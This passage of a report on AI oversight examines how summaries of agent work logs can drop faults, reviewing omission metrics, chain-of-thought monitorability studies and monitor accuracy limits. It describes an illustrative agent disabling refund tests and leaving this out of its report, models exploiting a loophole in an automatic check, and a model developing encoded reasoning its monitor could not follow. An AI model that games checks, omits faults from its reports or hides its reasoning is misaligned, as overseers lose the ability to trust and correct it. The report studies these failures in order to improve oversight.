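Some people reported errors even in sound reasoning, so the raw detection rates overstate how well readers detect faults. A missing step raised the share who reported an error by 24 percentage points over that baseline, while a contradiction or an invented detail raised it by more than 50. Missing steps were also the most common error in the ordinary reasoning of six models, and AI judges were much worse at detecting them than the other two errors. Replacing the human overseer with an AI monitor may therefore still let missing steps go undetected.

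Participants could at least compare the reasoning with the picture and description, which a manager who reads only the billing agent's report can't do. But moral judgments are a difficult test because people can disagree about the right answer. Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", made people less likely to report errors, although it didn't increase their stated trust.

The layout of an explanation also affects how well people catch errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning in a study with 50 people. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at detecting and locating errors with plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms about correct reasoning, and to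 high trust with little willingness to check.

### Applying these results to overseers

Most of these participants were members of the public doing short tasks for small payments. An engineering manager knows more about the work and has more to lose from a mistake, so they should do better on familiar problems. But expertise only partly protects people from being misled. The law students in the bail study trusted a model that broke the students' own rules when its explanation hid the violations. The manager's task is also much larger than checking a paragraph of reasoning.

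The planted faults create another difference. Participants often knew that they were looking for errors, and errors were common in what they saw. Suppose instead that 5% of work reports omit something important, and that managers raise concerns at the rates Park and colleagues found. The chance that a report with a concern really has an omission is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.394}{0.05\times0.394+0.95\times0.155}\approx12\%.$$

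In 1,000 reports, managers would catch about 20 of the 50 omissions and raise about 147 false alarms. After enough false alarms, they might stop raising concerns. These rates come from a very different task, but the problem will arise wherever faults are rare and readers often suspect reports that have none.

Planted errors are also easier to define than many real ones. Lim and colleagues put exactly one error in each faulty piece of reasoning and checked its location by hand. An agent's mistake may instead come from an early assumption that was reasonable but turns out not to suit the user.

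In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer, which is closer to an overseer's situation. Seeing the agent's steps gave people useful context but could also justify overreliance. The agent's built-in assumptions made checking harder. People's own ideas of what counted as correct also changed as they checked, a difficulty that a fixed list of planted errors would not capture.

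People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said long, repetitive chains of thought overwhelmed them and they struggled to trace conclusions back to premises. They wanted shorter versions that highlighted the assumptions and turning points. The apartment experiments suggest that highlighting can help, but only if the summariser picks the right details. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that language models were poor at identifying the important steps by reading.

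## Measuring what a summary has dropped

Readers often miss omissions, so it would help to measure what a summary has dropped before anyone relies on it. Omissions are also common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-generated summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions but only five invented statements.

Fidelity and the normalised simulatability gain compare predictions with a model's answers, so neither shows which facts a summary leaves out. CTXGAP comes closer because it uses questions about the full record. Researchers have developed several other methods, but each can miss a serious omission.

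Suppose the billing agent's full record contains 20 facts, and an engineer has weighted each one by how much it should affect the manager's decision.

| Weight of each fact | Facts in the record | Facts in the summary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 | The agent renamed a file |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | The new code rounds each line separately |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | The agent disabled all 30 refund tests |

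### Counting facts

The simplest measure splits the record into atomic facts, which are statements too small to divide further, and checks whether the summary contains each one. For example, "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" becomes two facts. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, write the score as

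$$S=\frac{|A_{\text{in}}|}{|A_{\text{in}}|+|A_{\text{out}}|},$$

where $A_{\text{in}}$ is the set of facts that the text covers and $A_{\text{out}}$ is the set that it leaves out. The billing summary keeps 15 of 20 facts, so its retention is 75%.

Dejl and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the missing facts. The first compares statements in pairs and counts a fact as covered if something in the text implies it. The second turns the facts into questions and compares the answers. The third gives the model everything at once and has it list what is missing. This last method was surprisingly effective, but it was less robust and gave less detailed results.

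Comparing pairs is easier to inspect, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. With $r$ statements in the summary and $c$ relevant facts in the record, the method makes $2rc+c(c-1)$ comparisons, including $c(c-1)$ between the record's own facts to find duplicates. The billing summary requires 980 comparisons. If the record contained 2,000 facts, it would require about four million.

The result also depends on how the program splits the text. If it split one trivial fact in the summary into five, retention would rise to 19 out of 24, or 79%, although the summary hadn't changed. More seriously, a simple count treats every fact as equally important, so a summary that left out the renamed file and included the disabled tests would still score 75%.

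### Weighting facts by importance

Giving more weight to important facts addresses this problem. If $w_i$ is the weight of fact $i$, then

$$\text{weighted retention}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A_{\text{in}}}w_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\frac{14\times1+1\times4}{16\times1+3\times4+1\times12}=\frac{18}{40}=45\%.$$

This is a much clearer warning than 75%, but it relies on the engineer's weights. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) bases the weights on how a fact affects a diagnosis. The method checks summaries of a patient's history against the doctor-patient conversation they came from. GPT-4 extracts the facts from the conversation, identifies those missing from the summary, and lists up to ten possible diagnoses. It then rates each fact's importance to those diagnoses. A missing fact adds 1 to the summary's penalty if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.

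A fact can also matter because it is the only evidence for an unlikely diagnosis. If the only sign of a Listeria infection is that the patient ate iceberg lettuce, a summary that leaves this out could stop the doctor from considering Listeria at all. By contrast, fever, chills and headaches can all point to the same inflammation, so a doctor who knows about one of them can manage without the others. MED-OMIT therefore groups facts that support or count against a diagnosis for the same underlying reason, and gives each fact in a group of $n$ a uniqueness score of $1/n$. The penalty for the whole summary is

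$$\sum_{f\,\in\,\text{omissions}}\max\left(i_f,\,u_f^0,\ldots,u_f^k\right),$$

where $i_f$ is the importance of fact $f$ and the $u_f$ are its uniqueness scores.

In one example, a summary for a patient with fatigue and dizziness left out five facts, for a total penalty of 1.8. Low haemoglobin accounted for 1, slightly reduced heart function for 0.5, and a trip to the mountains of Vermont for 0.1. But the trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, so the quality of the weights depends on the list of diagnoses.

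Three doctors checked 330 facts from 60 conversations. They judged whether the summary had omitted each fact without seeing MED-OMIT's answers, and agreed with it 80% of the time. They agreed with its ratings of how important the facts were 89.3% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they saw the ratings first and only had to change those they disagreed with.

MED-OMIT also can't measure partial omissions, so it treats dropping "severe" from "severe pain" as losing the whole fact. And any weighted total can hide which facts are missing. Suppose a second billing summary mentions the disabled refund tests but leaves out all three facts of weight 4 and ten of weight 1. It also retains 45% by weight, and only 35% by count, but the manager would be much better off with it. A list of the most important missing facts would therefore help the manager more than the score.

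Lin and colleagues learn what is important from clinicians' past decisions. They trained a model on hospital notes from 5,000 admissions and clinicians' summaries of them to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would cover. For a new AI-generated summary, the model picks the 100 sentences from the notes that it ranks highest, and a language model checks which of them the summary leaves out.

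Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed 56.4% as clinically meaningful, but both confirmed only 28.4%. When importance was based on GPT-5-mini's judgement instead of past decisions, these figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. Past decisions were the better guide to importance, although the two clinicians often disagreed. The researchers didn't measure how many omissions the method missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each admission.

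This approach would probably also reproduce the oversights of past authors. If engineers rarely mentioned disabled tests in their reports, a model trained on those reports would learn to treat disabled tests as unimportant.

### Asking questions about the summary

Another approach is to test whether a reader can answer questions from the summary. QAEval, which Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, introduced, starts with a reference summary written by a person. A program picks out the noun phrases in the reference and writes a question that each one answers. A second model then tries to answer the questions from the summary under test. If $Q$ is the set of questions, $r_q$ the correct answer to question $q$, and $a_q$ the answer found in the summary, the score is

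$$\text{QAEval}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\text{match}(a_q,r_q).$$

The match score is either all-or-nothing, with 1 for identical wording and 0 for anything else, or a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how many words the two answers share. A question the summary doesn't answer scores 0.

Deutsch and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings. When they averaged the scores over 48 sets of documents, the resulting ranking of summarisation systems was close to the human one, with a correlation of about 0.9. For individual summaries, the correlation was only 0.33 to 0.46. QAEval uses about 110 questions to score one summary but more than 5,000 to score a system, so its mistakes probably average out only for systems. It is therefore much more useful for choosing between two summarisers than for deciding whether to approve a single report.

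Many of the mistakes came from comparing wording. In one case, the model's answer, "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri", was correct but earned little or no credit because the reference answer was "The February assassination". When the summary contained an answer and the model gave one, a person accepted 84% of the model's answers, while exact matching accepted 30.5%. Current language models would probably do much better, but they wouldn't fix gaps in the questions. QAEval turns a sentence about a Turkish novelist's arrest into a question about who was arrested, so no question tests whether the summary includes the novelist's nationality. QAEval also can't detect the loss of anything missing from the reference, so the billing summary could score 100% if a senior engineer wrote a reference that didn't mention the refund tests.

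QuestEval, from Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, avoids the need for a reference summary by writing questions from the source document itself. Its recall, which is a form of weighted retention, is

$$\text{Rec}(D,S)=\frac{\sum_{q}W(q,D)\,\big(1-Q_A(\epsilon\mid S,q)\big)}{\sum_{q}W(q,D)},$$

where $D$ is the source, $S$ the summary and $W(q,D)$ the importance of question $q$. $Q_A(\epsilon\mid S,q)$ is the probability that the summary doesn't answer the question. QuestEval also measures precision by writing questions from the summary and checking whether the source gives the same answers. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

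QuestEval's question weights come from a model trained on news articles and their published summaries. The model learns to treat a question as important if an editor's summary would answer it. *QFS-Composer* (2026) describes this weighting as QuestEval's novelty, but in the original tests it raised the average correlation with human ratings only from 0.331 to 0.335. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge that importance depends on the reader, since a buyer and a seller may look for different things in the same contract.

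A more serious flaw is that QuestEval's recall checks whether the summary answers a question, but not whether the answer is right. Suppose each fact in the billing record produces one question, with the engineer's weights, and the models make no mistakes. The original summary has a recall of 45% and a precision of 100%, which gives a final score of 62%. Now suppose the summary also misstates the most important fact by claiming that all 30 refund tests ran. The question "How many refund tests ran?" now has an answer, so recall rises to 75%. Precision falls only to 15 out of 16, or 94%, and the false claim raises the final score to 83%. Grading the answers for correctness, as CTXGAP does, would prevent this.

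### Rating legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model rate a chain of thought on two scales, legibility and coverage. Legibility is how easily the person who set the task could follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final answer. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, use coverage to mean whether a summary includes a given sentence from the notes. Subhash and colleagues similarly found that papers on explanations often use one term for different quantities.

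| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the prompt | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Only small pieces make sense | Just a few relevant steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense | Some steps, but several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with a few difficult phrases | Most of the necessary steps |
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout | All of the necessary steps |

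Suppose the question asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A text that only computes the square root of 25 scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage. A complete explanation in German, in reply to a question in English, scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. To score a model, the researchers average its ratings over many answers and divide by 4:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i,$$

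where $c_i$ is the coverage rating of answer $i$. They calculate legibility in the same way.

To validate the ratings, Emmons and colleagues took a good solution to a chemistry problem and removed more and more of its steps. They adjusted the rater's instructions until the rater gave the scores they expected. They then damaged a larger set of real chains of thought, for instance by deleting random paragraphs or an important step. Coverage fell, while legibility often stayed high. Encoding the text or filling it with nonsense lowered legibility. The rater can therefore detect obvious damage, but the researchers acknowledge they don't know all the ways reasoning might be incomplete in practice.

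All five models tested averaged at least 95% on both scales. These figures cover only hard questions that the models answered correctly. This restriction prevents a model's confusion from lowering its score, but also excludes the wrong answers an overseer most needs to catch.

A text can also get full marks without reflecting how the model reached its answer. In one of the researchers' examples, the text correctly works out that the triangle's longest side is 5. It then rejects this, applies an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and gets 2.92, but the model still answers 5. The text scores 4 on both scales because the necessary steps appear somewhere in it. The billing summary could score well for a similar reason, because a rater might be able to follow how the agent arrived at its new code without learning that it had disabled tests.

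Clear writing is an especially poor sign of completeness. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tasks where the automatic check had a known loophole. After training that rewarded only passing the check, the models' reasoning averaged 4.00 for legibility and 0.81 for coverage on coding tasks, and 4.00 and 0.98 on translating mathematical statements into a formal language.

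### Measuring information

Anwar and colleagues also measure how closely a model's reasoning is tied to its output. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought and $O$ the output. The conditional mutual information between the reasoning and the output is

$$I(O;Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(O\mid Z,X)}{p(O\mid X)}\right].$$

Conditional mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. Suppose that, from the same prompt, a billing agent rounds each line in half of its attempts and only the total in the other half. Its reasoning carries one bit of information about that choice if it always shows which method the agent will use, and none if it is the same in both cases.

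To estimate this quantity, the researchers run the model 16 times on one prompt. They compare the probability of an output $o_i$ after its own chain of thought $z_i$ with its average probability after all 16:

$$\hat I_i=\log_2 \pi(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log_2\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model itself assigns. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the estimate is $\log_2 4$, or two bits. When training models to raise this estimate, the researchers divide it by the output's length so that longer outputs gain no advantage.

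If the information is zero, the reasoning can't help a monitor judge the output. But a positive value doesn't guarantee that it will help. If $Y$ is the property that a monitor is looking for, such as whether the agent disabled tests, then

$$\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the whole output}}=\underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the property}}+\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid Y,X)}_{\text{about the rest of the output}}.$$

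All of the information could be in the last term, which covers everything about the output except that property. For example, the reasoning or a summary might show exactly how the agent rounds invoices but nothing about the refund tests. Disabling the tests might take one line among thousands, so mentioning it would add little to the total information.

A text may also carry information that a person can't read. If the agent wrote "blue" whenever it was going to round each line and "green" whenever it was going to round the total, the text would still carry one bit. Something similar happened when Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for solving equations while making a monitor predict that it would fail. In one run, the model developed encoded reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had by far the highest information estimate, although the model became much worse at the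 equations. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so it measures how much information the model, rather than a person, can get from the text.

The information estimate also tracks detection better on some tasks than on others. When training rewarded models for avoiding a monitor's suspicion, the estimate's correlation with the monitor's accuracy was 0.84 on coding tasks but only 0.08 on the formal translation task.

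### Planting known facts

An overseer can also insert a known problem into a record and check whether it appears in the summary. For example, an engineer might add to a copy of an old log an entry showing that the agent had disabled the refund tests, then have the usual program summarise the log. If $m$ of $n$ planted problems appear in the summaries, the estimated retention for problems of that kind is $m/n$. The engineer knows exactly what to look for and doesn't have to list every fact in the record.

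Small tests can give false confidence, however. If all 20 planted problems reached the summaries, the summariser could still be missing up to 14% of such problems, at 95% confidence, since $1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.14$. The test also reveals little about problems the engineer didn't think to plant, and a planted entry may stand out more than a real one.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change a fact that is already in the source instead of adding one. For example, they change a statement that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well to nearly two thirds. They keep the summary the same and measure how much less likely a language model considers it:

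$$\Delta=\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X'),$$

where $X$ is the original source, $X'$ the altered one, and $\ell$ the average log-probability of each token in the summary $S$. A summary that includes the fact should become less likely, while one that omits it should hardly change.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair included a certain fact and the other left it out. Given a random summary that omitted its fact and another that included it, the method ranked the two correctly 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model. The best method that used only the text ranked them correctly 64% of the time.

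Some of this success came from sensitivity to wording. When the researchers reworded the facts without changing their meaning and subtracted the effect of the rewording, the score for a simpler version of the method, which altered each fact once, fell from 71–78% to 59–62%. Guessing would give 50%. Karkehabadi and colleagues also leave the user to choose which facts to test, so someone would have to suspect that the refund tests mattered before checking whether the summary mentioned them.

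### Deciding what should be there

All of these measures compare the summary with something else, such as a list of facts, a reference summary or a rater's idea of the necessary steps. Dejl and colleagues think it is practically impossible to identify a definite set of facts that a response should contain, so they measure completeness against a chosen set of documents. Even with a complete record, someone must decide what matters. If the engineer had given the disabled refund tests a weight of 1 instead of 12, weighted retention would have been 62% instead of 45%.

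An engineer who already knows how much the refund tests matter can simply tell the manager about them. So the measures are probably most useful for testing a summariser on past jobs, after someone has worked out which facts mattered. A good result would give the manager some confidence in summaries of similar jobs, but not in summaries of a job with a new kind of fault.

None of the measures can detect what the full record leaves out. A summary could keep every fact in the billing agent's chain of thought and score 100%, but it wouldn't mention the former employee's comment. Planting a problem in the task, instead of in the record, can expose such gaps. In one of Anwar and colleagues' maths tasks, the automatic check accepted any negative number as correct. Some models learned to write plausible reasoning with correct intermediate steps and then give an answer that exploited the loophole.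 An accurate summary of that reasoning would have left out the loophole too.

This gap may be growing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. It also cites Google DeepMind's report that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish legibility scores but list faithfulness tests as a separate requirement, because readable reasoning can still be unfaithful.

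## How much detail can be lost before errors go unseen

A score for how much detail an explanation retains doesn't show how likely an overseer is to catch an error. Shortening an explanation removes some traces of errors and makes the remaining traces easier to notice, so it can help or harm oversight.

### A simple model of catching a fault

An illustrative model with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Let $s$ be the chance that the trace of a fault survives in whatever the manager reads. For the billing agent, the trace might be the log entry showing that it disabled the refund tests. Let $v$ be the chance that the manager notices the trace if it is there. Then

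$$P(\text{catch})=s\times v.$$

| What the manager reads | Trace survives ($s$) | Manager notices it ($v$) | Manager catches the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Two pages | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Five lines | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Two pages, if faults rarely survive | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

The full record contains the entry, but a manager skimming thousands of lines will probably miss it. A five-line summary is easy to read closely but will probably leave the entry out. A two-page summary doubles the chance of catching the fault compared with the full record, but only if faults survive summarizing as often as ordinary facts. If $s$, the probability that a fault survives, is only 0.1, the chance of catching it falls to 0.07, about a third of the chance with the full record. With these numbers, the two-page summary is better than the full record only if $s$ is above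 $0.2/0.7\approx0.29$.

Summaries may well omit faults more often than other facts. An agent that hasn't noticed its mistake has no reason to report it, and a summariser that learns from past reports will drop whatever those reports rarely mention. A summary could therefore keep, for example, 60% of all facts but only 10% of serious faults.

The two chances can also affect each other. A summariser may raise $s$ but lower $v$ if it fits in more faults by mentioning each one briefly, because a vague mention such as "I adjusted the refund tests" counts as a trace but is easy to miss.

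### When the trace is missing

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested what happens when $s$ is zero. A program took correct runs of a simulated customer support agent and made one change to each, such as having the agent issue a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. This produced 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply to the customer stayed exactly the same.

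A small language model that read only the customer's request and the reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type. But that text was identical in the matching clean runs, so the model flagged those just as often, and its apparent success came entirely from false alarms. A test of a monitor should therefore subtract the rate at which it flags clean versions of the same jobs from the rate at which it flags faulty ones.

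When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs. In a later test, it read every step but was told to judge only the reply, and the gap between its flag rates for faulty and clean runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69. So $v$ depends on what readers are looking for as well as on how much they read. When the model checked each step, though, it still missed most of the false promises that the program had added to some replies.

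Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a general limit on what any monitor can detect. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of texts that the monitor reads after clean runs, and $P_1$ the distribution after faulty ones. The monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty runs it flags and the share of clean runs it clears, and

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

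The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a summary reveals a fault with probability $s$ and otherwise reads like the summary of a clean job, TV equals $s$. When $s$ is 0.1, even a perfect reader is right at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Many readers fall far short of the limit. Xu had nine language models look for cases in which a system revealed one customer's data to another. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100% on these, but the language models averaged 60.9%. Asking the models, in one added sentence, whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. Telling a reader what to check can therefore raise $v$ greatly without shortening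 the text.

### Ideal readers and real ones

A summary made only from the record can't contain more information about a fault than the record does. This follows from a standard result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. If $X$ is the full record, $Y$ is whether the agent made a serious mistake, and $t(X)$ is the summary, then

$$I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information in bits.

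The statistician David Blackwell proved a related result about decisions in the early 1950s. An ideal reader, who can process any amount of text without effort or error, does at least as well on any decision with the record as with the summary, because they could always produce the summary from the record and act on that.

Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one account is at least as useful as another for every decision, someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise. Many pairs of summaries therefore can't be ranked overall. If one covers only the refund tests and the other only the rounding rule, nobody can produce either from the other, so each is better for some decisions.

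These results apply to a summariser that adds nothing from outside the log. A summariser that reran the refund tests could report a result that isn't in the log.

Real readers have limited time and attention. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of information that depends on the reader. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction methods available to a particular reader. The usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is

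$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),$$

where the first term is the smallest average prediction error that the reader can achieve without $X$, and the second is the smallest with it. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted message has, but it is almost useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Decryption therefore increases usable information, although it adds nothing in the ordinary sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what observers with limited computing power can learn from data.

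Like decryption, a summary can help the manager by making the relevant part of a five-hour log readable. Unlike decryption, it also discards information, so it helps overall only if it makes the record easier to use by enough to outweigh what it leaves out.

Leaving things out can also direct a reader's attention. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-intentioned adviser and a reader for whom processing information takes effort. Full information is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue. When there are several, the adviser can sometimes improve the reader's decision by withholding information about some so that the reader attends to others. This supports shortening the record of a complicated job, but an agent may not be as well-intentioned as this adviser. A long report isn't necessarily candid either. In the model in *Attention Manipulation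 and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013), someone may deliberately overload a reader to conceal information.

### Evidence on length and detection

No published experiment appears to have measured how often people catch faults in summaries of the same record at several lengths. The closest is the experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which medium-length explanations did best. The 95% intervals for how often participants recognised a wrong answer are 13% to 42% for short explanations, 36% to 71% for medium ones and 17% to 49% for long ones. The pattern resembles the one in the illustrative table, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

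There is more direct evidence for AI monitors. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 52 malicious tasks on an isolated computer, such as disabling its firewall or adding a hidden user. Language models that monitored each step of the agents' work typically caught 65% to 85% of the tasks. The researchers then tried hierarchical summarisation, which summarises individual interactions and then condenses those summaries into an overall report. This improved detection by up to 13%, or at most about seven more of the 52 tasks. The gain was larger for the stronger of the two monitors they compared.

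The runs were limited to 15 steps, so the result may not apply to a five-hour job. The researchers report detection only for malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Part of the gain may have come from judging a run as a whole instead of one step at a time. Still, the result suggests that AI monitors can benefit from a shorter account. In one of the study's examples, a monitor that saw only an agent's commands correctly flagged an attempt to overheat a processor, while a monitor that also read the agent's reasoning mistook the commands for a legitimate stress test.

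Shortening doesn't always help AI monitors, since it made OwlSight worse at detecting sabotage in chains of thought. The effect of length also varies between models. Xu tested seven models on records of 2 to 64 turns and gave each one a second run and a rule for comparing the two. As the records grew longer, two models became less accurate, by up to 39 percentage points, while the others held steady or improved. Accuracy declined smoothly when averaged across models, but not for any individual model.

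Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*, ran detection software on chest X-rays of 335 patients with lung nodules. The software found 56.1% of the nodules in uncompressed images, 54.9% after 10:1 compression and 52.2% after 50:1. Only the drop at 50:1 was statistically significant, and the false-positive rate also fell, from 13% to 10%.

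Compressing the images fifty-fold reduced detections only from 188 to 175. A work report would probably degrade more sharply, because a summariser can drop a log entry entirely, whereas image compression removes fine detail but leaves most of a large nodule visible.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose managers review jobs containing 100 faults, of which 95 are rounding errors and five are disabled tests. The two-page summaries preserve rounding errors 60% of the time but never mention disabled tests. Managers who read these summaries catch about 40 of the 100 faults, compared with 20 for managers who read the full records. The summaries look twice as good on average, but managers who rely on them will miss all five disabled tests, while those who read the full records would catch about one.

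An average can also hide whether repeated checks will help. Suppose the billing agent disables tests in ten separate jobs, and the manager has a 10% chance of catching this each time. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catch is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx65\%.$$

The manager would probably discover the habit eventually. But the same 10% average could come from a summariser that always reports disabled tests in one project out of ten and never in the other nine, perhaps because those nine use a template with no place for them. In those nine projects, the manager would never learn of disabled tests from the summaries, however many they read.

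Summaries may well all omit the same details, because the same model often writes every one with the same instructions. Running the MUSE program again would likewise never have revealed the bank's surname rule, which was too rare for the program to evaluate. Repeated readings can also share a weakness. Mohammadi found that a majority vote over three readings by the same model was not measurably better than one reading.

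### Auditing a sample

A company can look for systematic omissions by comparing a random sample of summaries with their full records. Suppose an auditor checks 300 pairs and finds no serious omission. If the true share of summaries with a serious omission were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx1\%,$$

so the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of summaries have a serious omission. This holds only if the auditor would recognise every serious omission in the sample. An auditor who spots only one in five can conclude only that the share is below about 5%. That is a real possibility, because the auditor has to find faults in the same long records that overwhelm the manager.

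Even a perfect auditor could be falsely reassured about rare faults. If 0.5% of jobs contain a serious fault, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none, and a summariser that omitted every serious fault would then pass. The 1% bound applies to all summaries, the great majority of which had no serious fault to report, so it barely constrains $s$. To estimate $s$, the auditor needs records with known faults, such as planted ones.

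An audit of 300 records would also take about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, if each record takes about two hours to read, as in CTXGAP.

Anthropic audited summaries when it introduced hierarchical summarisation to detect misuse of Claude's ability to operate computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes compressing interactions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens into summaries of a few hundred tokens each. A model could then read hundreds of these summaries together and find patterns that no single interaction revealed. For instance, clicking a button on a website might be part of ordinary software testing or of a click farm defrauding advertisers.

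Staff compared summaries of individual interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the activity was harmful. They checked a report on a user's overall activity only if a reviewer agreed that it indicated a possible violation. The reviewer then read the interactions the report cited and a random sample of others. This is a good way to confirm a suspicion, but it doesn't catch misuse that a report left out, because reviewers never check a report that looks innocent.

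### No universal threshold

No single level of retention is safe for every job, partly because faults differ in cost. In the example with 100 faults, let each missed rounding error cost one unit and each missed case of disabled tests cost $c$. The expected cost of the missed faults is

$$76+4c\ \text{ with the full records},\qquad 55.1+5c\ \text{ with the two-page summaries}.$$

The full records are the better choice if $c$ is more than about 21, even though managers who read them catch half as many faults. Counting the managers' time would raise this break-even point. If disabled tests accounted for only one fault in 100, $c$ would have to be over 100 for the full records to be better.

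Radiologists haven't settled on one limit either, although compression is much easier to measure in images than in prose. *Lossy Image Compression in a Preclinical Multimodal Imaging Study* cites professional recommendations with maximum ratios from 5:1 to 24:1 for MRI and from 5:1 to 12:1 for CT. According to *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications*, Canada's radiology association set limits by type of scan and body part after a study with 100 readers, but excluded computer-aided diagnosis. The acceptable loss can also depend on how doctors will use an image: *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* reports that US rules prohibit irreversible compression of mammograms for final interpretation but allow compressed images from earlier examinations.

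An overseer can also accept a much shorter summary if the full record remains available. In the illustrative model, a two-page summary that rarely preserves faults gives the manager a 7% chance of catching one. Searching the full record gives a 20% chance. If the manager did both, and the two chances were independent, the chance of catching the fault would be $0.07+0.93\times0.2\approx26\%$. Few managers would do this for every job, but they could do it when the stakes are high or something in the summary looks odd. If the company has deleted the full record, nobody can recover what the summary omitted, so the summary has to meet a much stricter standard.

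## Keeping omitted detail within the overseer's reach

Keeping the full record helps managers only if they can find the part they need, such as the log entry for the disabled refund tests.

### Linking claims to the record

A layered account puts a short summary on top and lets the reader open the evidence beneath each claim. For example, the manager could click on "all tests pass" to see the output of the test run. The company could also reserve the deepest layer for auditors, much as EU law lets a court examine a trade secret that the customer can't see. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a layered design for AI answers to scientific questions. The reader clicks on a sentence to see the separate claims it makes, then opens a claim to see excerpts for and against it. The excerpts come from every source the answer cites, because sources attached to other sentences often hold important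 evidence.

An agent that links its own claims to evidence can cite real evidence that doesn't support the claim, such as a test result from before its latest change. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which a program, rather than the agent, turns each recorded tool call and its result into a log entry. Any claim about what happened must cite the log instead of the agent's summary. A component with read-only access then lists the other claims to check, citing log entries where it can. It finishes the list before any checking starts, so the evidence can't influence which claims the system examines.

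The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) also checks the links. It rejects any evidence that lacks a locator, such as a log event's identifier, before considering the claim. It then looks up the source and, where possible, checks it mechanically, for example by comparing a recorded action with the final system state.

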